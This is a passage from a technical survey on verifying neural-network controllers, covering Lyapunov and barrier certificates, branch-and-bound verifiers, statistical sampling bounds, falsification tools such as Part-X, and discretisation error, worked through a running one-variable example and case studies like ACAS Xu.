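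In the running example, the equilibrium is 0, and $V(x)=x$ is a natural first choice because the state is never negative. The change in $V$ is then $x^+-x$, which equals the control $u=-0.5x+b(x)$.

| $x$ | $x^+$ | change in $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 0.705 | 0.8525 | 0.1475 |
| 0.71 | 1.355 | 0.645 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The worst violation is again at 0.71. $V$ fails to decrease from about 0.7035 to 0.7164, an interval almost twice as wide as the set of unsafe initial states. From 0.705, for instance, the state jumps to 0.8525 but then falls to 0.426, 0.213 and on towards 0. The trajectory converges, but the violation still rules out this $V$ as a proof. The two ends of the interval are worse because the control there is exactly zero, so the state never moves and no other choice of $V$ could decrease.

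### A region that trajectories cannot leave

The decrease condition helps only while the trajectory stays inside the region that the search has checked. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees around the origin and shrinks it by a tenth, and let $V$ be the squared distance from the origin. From anywhere in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, a step reduces $V$ by 19%. But the state (0.9, 0.9) moves to about (0, 1.15), which is outside the square, where a real controller might behave differently.

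The remedy is to certify a *sublevel set*, the states with $V(x)<\rho$, for a $\rho$ small enough that the set fits inside the checked region. Since $V$ only decreases along trajectories there, a trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. In the rotating system, $\rho=1$ gives the largest disc that fits in the square. In the running example, $\rho$ can be as high as 0.7035, so every trajectory that starts with $V(x)<0.7035$ converges to 0. The set of all starting states that lead to the equilibrium is called its *region of attraction*, and a certified sublevel set is guaranteed to lie inside it.

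The verifier α,β-CROWN works on boxes, and sublevel sets are rarely boxes. Li and colleagues therefore restate the condition for a box $B$ around the set. At every state in $B$, one of two things must hold:

- $V(x)\ge\rho$, so the state is outside the set and does not matter;
- $V$ decreases by the required factor, and the next state is still in $B$.

Branch and bound can discard a small box as soon as its bounds prove either of these. The state must stay in $B$ because $V$ may also be below $\rho$ outside $B$. In continuous time, the motion must instead not point out of $B$ wherever the sublevel set touches the edge of $B$.

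Disturbances become extra search variables, and they may make $V$ rise slightly. If the search proves that $V$ at the next state is at most $(1-\kappa)V(x)+\nu$ for every allowed disturbance, then trajectories cannot leave the sublevel set $V\le\rho$ as long as $\nu/\kappa\le\rho$. For example, the system $x^+=0.5x+w$ with $|w|\le0.1$ and $V=|x|$ has $\kappa=0.5$ and $\nu=0.1$, so $\nu/\kappa=0.2$. The state may never settle at 0, but once it is between −0.2 and 0.2 it stays there.

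To prove safety but not convergence, the search can use a *barrier function* $h$, which is positive inside a chosen set of safe states and zero on its boundary. The search checks that $h$ never falls faster than $\alpha h$ for some positive constant $\alpha$. $h$ can then fall where it is large but not at the boundary, so no trajectory leaves the set.

### The gap around the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, the change in $V$ is zero, so its maximum over any region containing the equilibrium is at least zero, and no solver can prove that it is negative. States near the equilibrium are also hard to verify. For example, if $x^+=0.5x$ and $V=x^2$, the true change is $-0.75x^2$. A verifier that bounds $V(x^+)$ and $V(x)$ separately on a box from $a$ to $b$ gets an upper bound of $0.25b^2-a^2$, which is negative only if $b<2a$. The bound is never negative on a box that touches 0, however small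 it is. The other boxes must shrink in proportion to their distance from 0, so covering the states from 1 down to $10^{-6}$ takes about 20 boxes, and far more in several dimensions.

Rounding adds to the problem. At $x=10^{-6}$, the decrease is less than $10^{-12}$. If $V$ is a network whose internal values are around 1, single-precision rounding errors of about $10^{-7}$ hide it.

Most methods therefore leave a small region around the equilibrium unchecked. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that excludes only states within $10^{-6}$ of the equilibrium. The paper puts the excluded radius at about $10^{-4}$ for the tool FOSSIL, $10^{-2}$ for LyZNet and 0.1, after rescaling, for a 2025 method based on α,β-CROWN. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues check only the shell $c_1\le V\le c_2$. A successful check proves that trajectories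 starting in the set $V\le c_2$ reach the set $V\le c_1$ in finite time and remain there.

The search does not show whether trajectories inside the hole converge. In discrete time, a state in the hole might also leave the certified region in a single step. A linear approximation around the equilibrium can often answer both questions. The running example needs no approximation, because the controller is exactly $-0.5x$ below 0.70.

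Excluding a larger region around the equilibrium matters less when disturbances never stop, since the state would not settle exactly at the equilibrium anyway. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) exclude a ball of radius 0.3 for a pendulum with angles between −π and π. They aim to prove that trajectories end up near the upright position and stay there, despite friction and an oscillating push.

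### Training against the worst violation

Since nobody can usually write down a suitable $V$, researchers train a network to serve as one, often together with the controller. *Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* alternates between training and searching:

1. Train on sampled states, with a penalty wherever $V$ is not positive or fails to decrease.
2. Search for states that violate either condition.
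3. Add them to the training data and return to step 1.
4. When the search finds no more violations, attempt a proof over the whole region. If this turns up a violation, return to step 3.

Gradient search suits step 2 because it is fast and finds larger violations nearby, which are more useful for training than borderline ones. For this reason, Hyperlyve, which trains only $V$ for a given controller, runs a local SQP search from each violation of the decrease condition.

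In the running example, the search maximises the control $u$. Outside the spike, $u$ rises towards the left, so with short steps every start above 0.70 leads to the spike and every start below 0.70 leads to 0. Five random starts all miss the spike 17% of the time. Suppose one of them finds it, and retraining then cuts the spike's height from 1 to 0.3. The change in $V$ at 0.71 is now −0.055, and the next state is never above 0.655. A global search from 0.01 to 1 finds that the maximum change in $V$ is −0.005, at $x=0.01$. Together with the algebra for the hole, this proves that every trajectory from the full range converges.

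If all five starts had missed the spike, the loop would have reached step 4 without removing it, and only the global search could have found it. The proof also has to come last, because any further training changes the networks it applies to.

Violations become harder to find as training goes on. Yarbrough and colleagues measured this on a two-link robot arm with a neural controller. Early in training, the verifiers Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found a violation within 3 seconds. Late in training, only one of the linear pieces that make up $V$ still contained a violation. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck timed out after an hour. α,β-CROWN starts with a gradient search, which evidently missed the violation.

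Li and colleagues point out that counterexample-guided training often needs a carefully chosen starting network and can produce networks that are hard to verify. Their alternative, *certified training*, includes the verifier's bounds in the training penalty. This is possible because bound propagation consists of ordinary matrix operations, so the bounds have gradients with respect to the network's weights. The procedure divides the region into boxes, penalises each box where the bound fails to prove the condition, and splits the boxes that are hard to prove. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, verification took a fifth as long as it did for a counterexample-trained model.

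### Stability as a competition problem

Because the decrease condition covers a single step, the controller, plant and $V$ can be combined into one function, and verifiers built for open-loop questions can check the condition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, with 80 instances based on the same kind of quadrotor. Each instance concerns the states in a randomly chosen ring $c_1<V(x)<c_2$. The system has six state variables, and the time limits average about 27 seconds per instance.

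A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations, which removes the sines and cosines. More tools can then handle the problem, but any proof applies to the network. Extending the proof to the original equations would require a bound on the network's approximation error.

LSNC-ReLU belongs to the competition's regular track, where α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its team built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The track has 24 benchmarks on subjects ranging from image recognition to power grids, so these totals are only a rough guide to performance on stability proofs. Another benchmark in the track, cersyve, has 12 instances on safety certificates over the entire state space.

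### Hyperlyve: one linear piece at a time

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with these two leading verifiers directly on stability problems. Hyperlyve uses a ReLU network for $V$, which is therefore linear on each of many regions with flat sides. The tool lists all the regions, then checks each one separately:

- A linear function is lowest at a corner, so evaluating $V$ at the corners shows whether it is positive.
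- The gradient of $V$ is constant within a region, so the rate of change of $V$ is a fixed weighted sum of the plant's rates of change. Branch and bound only has to deal with the curvature of the closed loop.

Hyperlyve lists the regions by starting from one and crossing each of its faces into the neighbouring regions. Each region of the network's first layer contains a separate set of second-layer regions, which lets many processors work without coordinating.

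The headline speed-up of over 150 times comes from this listing step on a single ACAS Xu network. Hyperlyve listed the network's 39,835 regions in 8.0 seconds, while the tools Relucent and RPM took 1,212 and 350 seconds. One of the other tools was faster on three small networks, but Hyperlyve was faster on large ones. It listed 6.4 million regions of an eight-input network in under 16 minutes, while both other tools ran out of time after an hour.

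The next table gives the time in seconds to verify a valid $V$. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, and the other two tools also had a data-centre graphics card.

| System | State variables | Neural controller | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | yes | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | no | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm | 4 | yes | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 143 |
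| Epidemic model | 6 | no | 21.8 | over 3,600 | 3.4 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | no | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | about 3 |

Only the pendulum and the arm have neural controllers, so the results with ten state variables do not carry over to neural controllers for systems of that size. The pendulum took 11 seconds and the arm 53 minutes, including training.

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking either condition for a ReLU $V$ is *co-NP-complete*. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but there is no known general way to write a short proof that none exists. Checking that $V$ is positive is easy if the corners of all the regions are given, but hard in general because the number of regions can grow exponentially.

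Hyperlyve's tests check that $V$ decreases throughout a given box, but not that trajectories stay in the box. For the arm, the box limits each angle and angular speed to π/8. An arm that is at its largest allowed angle and still moving outwards leaves the box immediately. The tests therefore support convergence from the largest sublevel set inside the box, but not necessarily from the box's corners. Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box when they report that Hyperlyve certifies larger regions than other tools.

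### Bounds that use curvature

Wei and colleagues speed up branch and bound in a different way. They train both the controller and $V$ as networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant, and derive limits on the curvature of $V$ from its weights. Suppose the search must prove that a function $\Phi$ is never negative on a box with midpoint $c$ and half-widths $v$. A Lipschitz constant $K$ gives the familiar lower bound $\Phi(c)-K\|v\|$, and a curvature limit $H$ gives another:

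$$\Phi(c)-|\nabla\Phi(c)|\cdot v-\tfrac12H\|v\|^2.$$

For $\Phi(x)=0.75x^2$ on the box from 0.45 to 0.55, with $K=H=1.5$, the Lipschitz bound is 0.113 and the curvature bound is 0.148. The true minimum is 0.152. A third bound also uses the curvature at the midpoint and a limit on how fast the curvature changes.

The curvature bound helps more as boxes shrink. In the worst case, the number of boxes needed for a tolerance $\delta$ grows like $(1/\delta)^{n/2}$ with the curvature bound, instead of $(1/\delta)^n$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. With six variables, a tolerance ten times tighter multiplies the number of boxes by a thousand instead of a million. These formulas require a smooth function, but the decrease condition is not smooth, partly because the controller's output has upper and lower limits, so Wei and colleagues derive a special bound for it. The disturbance adds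 no search variables, because the worst disturbance always pushes in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest, and its effect can be computed from a formula.

The table shows how long each tool took to check the decrease condition when $V$ has two layers. dReal is a general solver for nonlinear constraints that runs on CPUs. The times in the other two columns were measured on a consumer graphics card.

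| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | about 989 s | 4.4 s | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle on a path | 2 | 3.8 s | invalid numbers | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | about 107 s | invalid numbers | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 h | invalid numbers | 13 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | invalid numbers | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | software error | 9.5 h |

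dReal's times for the pendulum and the third-order system leave out two and three of the four trials, which exceeded an hour. α,β-CROWN's failures on five systems are numerical or software faults, so they do not show how fast its method would be. The last column shows how quickly the cost still grows. Going from four to six state variables multiplied the time by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 68.

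For the pendulum, the resulting region covers 72% of the state range, compared with 29% for an earlier neural method and 23% for a standard linear controller. Wei and colleagues set the level $\rho$ to the lowest value of $V$ at sampled points on the edge of the range. None of the three conditions they report times for covers the edge between those points, where $V$ could fall below $\rho$ and let trajectories leave the range. The search also accepts a condition once its bounds are within $\delta$ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. This is harmless only if the required decrease is larger than $\delta$.

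Branch and bound can also use bounds that hold only with a stated probability. The November 2026 paper *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* does this for networks that imitate a nonlinear MPC. Even an exhaustive search can therefore discard a box that contains a violation.

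## What each method proves when it finds no failure

A counterexample is equally valid whichever method found it, because anyone can replay it. Depending on the method, a run that finds no counterexample can prove that no allowed input fails, put an upper bound on how common failures can be, or show only that the inputs it tried were safe.

| Method | What a run without a failure shows | What this depends on |
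|---|---|---|
| $N$ independent random samples | With 95% confidence, fewer than about $3/N$ of the inputs fail | The samples follow the distribution of interest |
| Guided black-box search | The inputs tried are safe | – |
| Gradient search | The inputs tried are safe, and small changes to the last one bring no improvement | The solver reached a local optimum |
| Exact search on a fitted model | The fitted model has no failure | The model matches the system, if the result is to apply there |
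| Lipschitz search | No input fails | The Lipschitz constant is valid |
| Mixed-integer programming, branch and bound, reachable sets | No input fails within the horizon | The encoding or enclosure is valid |
| Lyapunov check | Trajectories from the certified set converge, however long they run | The check covers the set's edge and the gap around the equilibrium |

### Independent samples

If a share $p$ of the inputs fail, $N$ independent samples all miss them with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

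$$p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

If $N$ randomly sampled inputs produce no failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that fewer than about $3/N$ of all inputs fail. For 1,500 simulations, the budget in the falsification competition, the bound is 0.2%. The 95% means that if more than 0.2% of inputs fail, a set of 1,500 samples will contain no failure less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this controller is safe.

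The derivation uses only whether each sample passes or fails, so the bound holds for any network, any plant and any number of variables. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many samples, and raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many. To bound the failure probability at one in a billion, a tester needs three billion simulations without a failure, which take 35 days at a thousand per second.

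When random search finds no failure, it bounds the failure rate only for the distribution it sampled from. On the requirement that a car stay below a speed of 120, random search ran 15,000 simulations without a failure, which bounds the failure rate at 0.02%. That bound applies to a driver who picks a new throttle position at random every few seconds. A driver who deliberately keeps the pedal down will produce the violating input far more often than once in 5,000 drives.

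In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) build the sample bound into the training of robot controllers. They train a network on scenarios, each with an initial state and a random sequence of disturbances, and then test it on newly drawn scenarios. They add any failures to the training set and restart training. If there are none, they enlarge the region of initial states and repeat the process.

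The test guarantees, with confidence at least $1-\delta$, that the probability of a scenario violating a safety constraint or falling short of a stated performance level is at most $\varepsilon$. By the same calculation as before, this takes $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ samples with no failures, or 6,905 if $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1%. Each test needs new scenarios, because a controller that has trained on a scenario will probably pass it. Repeated testing also makes a wrong acceptance more likely. If a loop retrains and retests ten times with a 5% chance of error each time, the probability that it accepts a controller that breaks the bound can be up to 40%.

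Curcio and colleagues report sampled safe regions with 6.14 times the volume of mathematically certified ones for a cart-pole and 224 times the volume for a quadrotor. A cart-pole has four state variables, so 6.14 times the volume corresponds to an increase of about 57% in each direction. The increase is also about 57% for the quadrotor if it has the usual 12 state variables. The sampled regions may contain sufficiently rare failures, whereas the certified regions exclude every failure under their modelling assumptions.

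### Why guided search does not earn the bound

In the running example, a local search that starts at 0.8 and moves to $x=1$ in steps of 0.002 runs about 100 simulations, all of them safe. None of them tests a state below 0.8, so the results would be the same if every state below 0.8 failed. A hundred safe independent samples would bound the share of failing states at 3%, but that bound doesn't apply to this search. The number of safe simulations in a guided search reflects how long it ran and is not evidence about the states it didn't visit.

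Independent restarts provide a statistical bound on failures. If 300 searches from random starting points all end without a failure, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of starting points lead to one. This includes starting points that themselves fail, so the same bound applies to the share of inputs that fail. The bound depends on the number of searches and does not tighten if each search runs more simulations.

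Simulated annealing is guaranteed to converge to the global optimum as the number of steps goes to infinity, provided the temperature falls slowly enough, but this guarantee gives no bound on the error after 1,500 steps. DIRECT's guarantee has the same limitation. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) call the lack of guarantees at a finite budget a major limitation that keeps falsification out of certification procedures.

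A method's success rate on known failures may not hold for a new controller. If annealing finds a known failure in 55% of runs, ten independent runs will all miss it only 0.03% of the time. Ten clean runs on a new controller do not give the same assurance, because a failure there may sit in a much narrower valley, where the success rate is unknown.

### A guarantee that depends on the solver

In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) state a theorem about how close a guided search comes to the worst case. They study three computer network controllers trained by reinforcement learning: Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video; Sage, which sets how fast a sender transmits data; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers.

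The tool, ReGuard, measures failure by *regret*, the difference between the controller's performance and the best that a set of standard methods achieves under the same conditions. This avoids counting low performance as a failure when the link is broken and no controller could do well. A second neural network learns to choose conditions, such as bandwidth and packet loss, that make the regret large. Under the conditions it found, the controllers lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance. Sage lost 64% on average, compared with 41% under randomly chosen conditions and 2% in normal use.

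Let $R^*$ be the largest regret under any allowed conditions and $R$ the regret that the search found. The theorem states that

$$R\ \ge\ R^*-\varepsilon-\delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the search fell short of the best score it could have reached, and $\delta$ is how far the set of standard methods falls short of the best reference controller. The proof assumes a value for $\varepsilon$, and nothing in the method computes one. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is conditional and that they do not claim any particular learning algorithm meets this assumption.

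The inequality is of little use without a known $\varepsilon$. In the running example, a local search that stops at $x=1$ finds a next state of 0.5, while the true maximum is 1.355. The corresponding theorem holds with $\varepsilon=0.855$, but calculating that number requires knowing the true maximum. Branch and bound computes its gap as it runs, so the user knows how far the answer may be from the true maximum.

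The search proves that the worst regret is at least as large as the regret it found. Anyone can confirm this without a theorem by rerunning the controller under the bad conditions. Hè and colleagues then add simple rules that override the controller in risky states, and repeat the search on the protected version. After three rounds, the average loss the search found for Sage had fallen from 64% to 4%. They conclude that the rules shrink the worst-case gap itself. There is good evidence that the original weaknesses are gone, particularly since the protected controllers also do better on hard conditions generated by other tools. But the 4% also comes from a guided search, so it is not an upper limit on the remaining loss.

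### Bounds that cover every input

When an exact method closes the optimality gap, its result covers every allowed input, including those it never evaluated. The guarantee has no confidence level and does not depend on how the inputs are distributed.

A run that stops early still leaves a valid bound, which can be enough to prove safety. In the table where branch and bound halves the running example's range, the upper bound on the next state after five halvings is 1.71, and the highest value found is 0.664. If the system were unsafe from 2 upwards instead of from 1, this bound would already prove it safe, even though the gap is still more than 1. The first linear program's bound of 41.5 is also valid, but too high to prove safety. The parts of the range that a search has discarded also stay proven safe, so an engineer can restrict the controller to them.

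Nothing similar holds for an unfinished guided search, which bounds the worst margin only from above.

### What certainty costs

In the running example, failing states fill 0.71% of the range, so 421 uniform samples have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. An even grid based on the true Lipschitz constant takes 503 evaluations, and the mixed-integer solver needs one split if it picks the middle neuron.

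Making the spike 100 times narrower but just as high shrinks the set of failing states to 0.0071% of the range and raises the Lipschitz constant to about 10,000.

| | Spike 0.02 wide | Spike 0.0002 wide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform samples | 421 | about 42,000 | 95% chance of finding the failure |
| Even grid with Lipschitz constant | 503 | about 50,000 | The maximum to within 0.1 |
| Splits on a neuron | 1 | 1 | The exact maximum |

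The number of evaluations in the Piyavskii–Shubert search, previously 67, would also grow roughly in proportion to the constant. The solver's first bound becomes 100 times looser, rising from 41.5 to about 4,118. But splitting the middle neuron at 0.71 still removes the whole error, because the solver can compute from the weights exactly where the network bends, however narrow the spike is.

The order reverses when the system is large or closed. To verify Sage exactly, an engineer would have to write equations for its neural network, the operating system's handling of packets, and the queues on the link, over hundreds of round trips. Hè and colleagues consider this intractable. A Lipschitz search doesn't require those equations, but it does require a valid Lipschitz constant, which is very hard to prove without them. Random sampling requires only running the system. If 1,500 independent trials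 of Sage turn up no failure, the bound on its failure probability is 0.2%, the same as for a controller with four neurons.

Problem size alone can also keep an exact solver from giving a useful guarantee, even when all the equations are available. In Strong and colleagues' comparison, exact solvers failed to solve a third of the open-loop problems within two hours each. A solver that times out with a loose bound provides less information than 1,500 samples would.

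### Part-X

Part-X tries to combine the efficiency of guided search with a statement about the inputs it has not tried. It estimates what share of the input space fails. In the 2026 competition it worked roughly as follows:

1. Collect at least 20 samples in each undecided box, then add 20 where the fitted surface promises the greatest improvement.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the samples in the box. At any point $x$, this gives a predicted margin $\hat m(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$.
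3. Compute $\hat m(x)\pm1.96\,s(x)$ at 500 random points in the box, and record the lowest and highest values. Do this 20 times and average the results.
4. If the average lowest value is clearly above zero, class the box as safe. If the average highest value is clearly below zero, class it as failing.
5. Cut each remaining box in two and repeat, until every box is decided, the boxes are too small to cut, or the run has used 2,000 simulations.

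Part-X also keeps taking some samples in boxes it has already classified, and reopens a box if the new samples no longer support its classification. It then estimates the failing share as the fraction of the space where the fitted surfaces predict a margin below zero.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 that recovers automatically from a dive, with three initial angles as the search variables. When the aircraft started at 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that 0.0687% of starts end in a crash, and 250,000 uniform samples gave 0.0679%. At 2,338.4 feet, another 250,000 uniform samples found no crash, which put an upper bound of 0.0012% on the share of starts that crash. Part-X found a crash in 4 of its 50 runs, which together used at most 250,000 simulations. It estimated the share at about 0.0003%, so the bound was probably correct, but the aircraft could still crash from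 some starting angles.

Neither method found a crash from a starting altitude of 2,400 feet, and Pedrielli and colleagues describe the system as completely non-falsifiable there. The lack of crashes is no stronger evidence here than at 2,338.4 feet, where 250,000 samples also produced none. The margins are stronger evidence, because the lowest altitude in any uniform sample was 62 feet when starting from 2,400 feet and less than an inch when starting from 2,338.4 feet. Proving from the 62-foot margin that no crash is possible would require a limit on how fast the margin can change between samples, which is again a Lipschitz constant.

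### Part-X's bounds in the competition

Khandait and colleagues list 95% bounds from Part-X on the share of inputs that fail for most of the competition's requirements, but they do not analyse these bounds or explain how they computed them. In the original Part-X paper, the bounds come from the spread of the estimates over 50 repeated runs, so the competition's bounds probably come from the spread over its ten runs.

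Random search provides a check, because dividing its failures by its total simulations directly estimates the share of inputs that fail. The table compares the two in the fixed input format. CC1, CC4 and CCx are requirements for five cars driving in a line. The search controls the first car's throttle and brake, and a conventional algorithm drives the others. NN and NNx are the requirements for the levitating magnet with its neural controller.

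| Requirement | Part-X: successful trials (of 10) | Part-X: 95% bounds on failing share | Random search: failures / simulations | Failing share from random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | 10 | 28.3% to 88.6% | 10 / 164 | about 6% |
| CC4 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 / 15,000 | below 0.02% |
| CCx | 10 | 0 to 0 | 6 / 8,380 | about 0.07% |
| NN | 10 | 0 to 13.6% | 10 / 2,772 | about 0.4% |
| NNx | 10 | 0 to 1.2% | 8 / 6,657 | about 0.1% |

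CC4 requires the last two cars to repeatedly spend five seconds at least 8 apart. Part-X found no violation and gave zero as both the lower and upper bound on the share of inputs that fail. That share is not zero, because ForeSee found violations in eight of ten trials, after 523 simulations on average. Random search also found no violation, but its bound of 0.02% is consistent with ForeSee's counterexamples.

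A search that misses every failure can easily estimate the failing share as zero. All of its samples have positive margins, so the fitted surface is positive wherever the model's uncertainty is low. If all ten runs miss the failures, all ten estimates are zero, and the interval based on their spread has no width. The spread measures only how close the estimates are to each other, so it can be zero even when they are all wrong.

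The running example shows the same effect in one variable. Part-X spaces its first 20 samples so that one falls in each twentieth of the range. The sample between 0.70 and 0.75 misses the spike 60% of the time. When it does, all 20 margins lie on the straight line $1-0.5x$, which the Gaussian process fits almost perfectly and with hardly any predicted error. The next 20 samples go mostly towards $x=1$, where the predicted margin is lowest, and Part-X can class the whole range as safe. With the narrower spike, the chance that ten runs all miss it in their first 20 samples is 96%.

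Pedrielli and colleagues prove bounds on the volume that Part-X misclassifies, but they assume that the parameters of the Gaussian process are known and that the first samples produce a model that passes cross-validation. Cross-validation checks whether the model can predict each sample from the others. In the running example, a model fitted to samples that all lie on a line passes this test perfectly, so the test cannot reveal the spike.

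On CCx, Part-X found violations in all ten trials but still reported zero. The fitted surface passes through every sample, so it must dip below zero at each counterexample. But Part-X measures the surface at random points, and the fixed format has 40 variables, 20 for the throttle and 20 for the brake. If the dip extends a tenth of the range to either side in every variable, it fills $0.2^{40}$ of the space, or about $10^{-28}$, and a random point has almost no chance of landing in it. Even if one batch did hit the dip, averaging over 20 batches could hide it. The real failing region must be much larger than the dip, since random search hits it about once in 1,400 tries, but a few dozen samples per box are too few to learn its shape in 40 dimensions.

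Part-X can also overestimate how much of the input space fails. Its lower bound for CC1 is 28.3%, although only about 6% of random inputs fail. One of the two estimates in the original Part-X paper counts undecided boxes as failing, and it was nearly four times too high on a test function with two variables. Something similar may have inflated the CC1 bound.

On the magnet, where the fixed format has only three variables, both intervals are wide but contain the estimate from random search. Having few variables does not guarantee a good result, though. The competition's F-16 benchmark also has three, and Part-X found no crash there and reported zero, while ConBO-LS found a crash in all ten trials. Part-X is useful for finding failures and showing where they cluster, but an upper bound of zero from it should not count as evidence of safety.

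### What 150 million simulations missed

Bak and Tran compared random simulation with a more systematic search on the compressed ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Their search rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. Each grid cell then produces a single command, so the search can run the network once per cell instead of bounding the ReLUs. It divides the possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 sets and works backwards from each in one-second steps, computing exactly which states could have led there. It stops when no earlier states remain or when the aircraft are far enough apart to count as a starting position. If a near-collision disappears when Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding, they refine the grid.

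The comparison used 150 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, in 100 batches of 1.5 million, and another 150 million in which the aircraft lose their vertical separation during the encounter. Batches of the second kind averaged 0.07 near-collisions each, so about 93% of them would contain none. A tester who saw no near-collisions in one such batch could correctly state that fewer than two in a million encounters fail, but the true rate was about one in 20 million.

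The simulations also gave a misleading picture of which encounters are dangerous, and could easily lead an engineer to conclude that a faster controlled aircraft is safe. In their same-altitude failures, the controlled aircraft always flew at 452 ft/s or less and the intruder at 928 ft/s or more. The backward search found a same-altitude collision with the controlled aircraft flying at 882 ft/s, and one at 964 ft/s in the other kind of encounter. It also found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 ft/s.

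When Bak and Tran limited the controlled aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, the search checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no failure. Because it covered every case, the result is a proof, but only for the system with rounding. The original networks could still fail between grid points. One remedy is to keep the rounding step in the deployed controller, which makes it behave like a large lookup table and usually reduces performance slightly. The search also checks for collisions only once a second. In this speed range, two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 ft/s and cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. A full proof would have to enlarge the zone to account for this motion.

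### Whether very small failure regions matter

If inputs in use follow the sampling distribution, a failure's share of the space is its probability. A failure that occurs once in 20 million encounters may then add little to the risk from engine faults and pilot error, and the effort of removing it may be more useful elsewhere. Designers of collision-avoidance systems reason this way when they simulate many encounters and compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system. Requiring no failures at all would be unrealistic because, as Bak and Tran note, a faster intruder with hostile intent can defeat any such system.

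The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the system runs. If a million cars each perform a manoeuvre ten times a day, a failure rate of 0.2% could mean 20,000 failures a day, while a rate of one in a million would mean ten. Running 1,500 simulations without a failure cannot rule out the 0.2% rate.

An average can also hide harm that the controller causes. In one of Bak and Tran's counterexamples, the aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. A system that does this would still pass a comparison of total near-collisions if it prevented more than it created. A regulator, or the aircraft's owner, might reasonably judge a collision the controller created differently from one it failed to prevent.

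The probability of failure under random sampling is mostly irrelevant against an adversary. An attacker who has a copy of the controller can search offline for as long as necessary, and one who also has the weights can use an exact solver. The attacker must still produce the input, which may require more precision than is possible if the failing region is very narrow. In the running example with the narrow spike, the failing states span 0.000071. An attacker who can set the state only to within ±0.001 would succeed in about 4% of attempts. That is 500 times the rate under uniform sampling, and the attacker may be able to try again.

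A failure can occupy a small volume of the input space without needing precise inputs. Suppose a vehicle leaves its lane whenever the side wind stays in the upper half of its range for 50 control steps in a row. If a tester draws the wind independently at each step, this happens with probability $2^{-50}$, about once in $10^{15}$ runs. An attacker could cause it without any accuracy, by pushing in the same direction throughout. Real wind could also cause it, because it often blows steadily for several seconds. A tester who draws one wind speed per run and holds it would find the failure in half the runs.

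## What a guarantee about the model leaves uncertain

A certificate rules out every failure in the model that the solver examined, including failures too rare for simulations to find. Whether it also rules them out in a real car depends on how closely the model matches the car. The cruise-control certificates assume that the equations describe both cars correctly and that the network's arithmetic is exact. Some also treat time as a series of separate steps.

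### Motion between steps

Suppose a cart must stay to the left of a wall at position 1. It starts at 0.8, moving towards the wall at speed 1, and the controller commands an acceleration of −2 for one second. Its position is then

$$p(t)=0.8+t-t^2.$$

The cart is back at 0.8 after one second, so a check once a second finds two safe positions. But halfway through the step, the cart is at 1.05, past the wall.

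A limit on speed can rule out violations between checks. If the margin changes at a rate of at most $R$ and is at least $c$ at two checks $\delta$ seconds apart, it cannot fall below $c-R\delta/2$ between them. The cart's speed never exceeds 1, so with checks 1 s apart it would need a margin of 0.5 at both, but it has only 0.2. Checking every 0.1 s would reduce the required margin to 0.05.

Forward Euler, the discretisation behind CLIPPER's certificates, adds a second error because it assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. For a weight on a frictionless spring with $\ddot x=-x$, each Euler step of length $\delta$ multiplies the size of the swing by $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, although the true size stays the same. The TORA benchmark is a cart on such a spring, and two of its controllers act every 0.5 s. Over their ten steps, Euler's method roughly triples the swing. This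 may explain why both controllers miss their target region in the discrete-time tests, although three tools prove that they reach it in continuous time.

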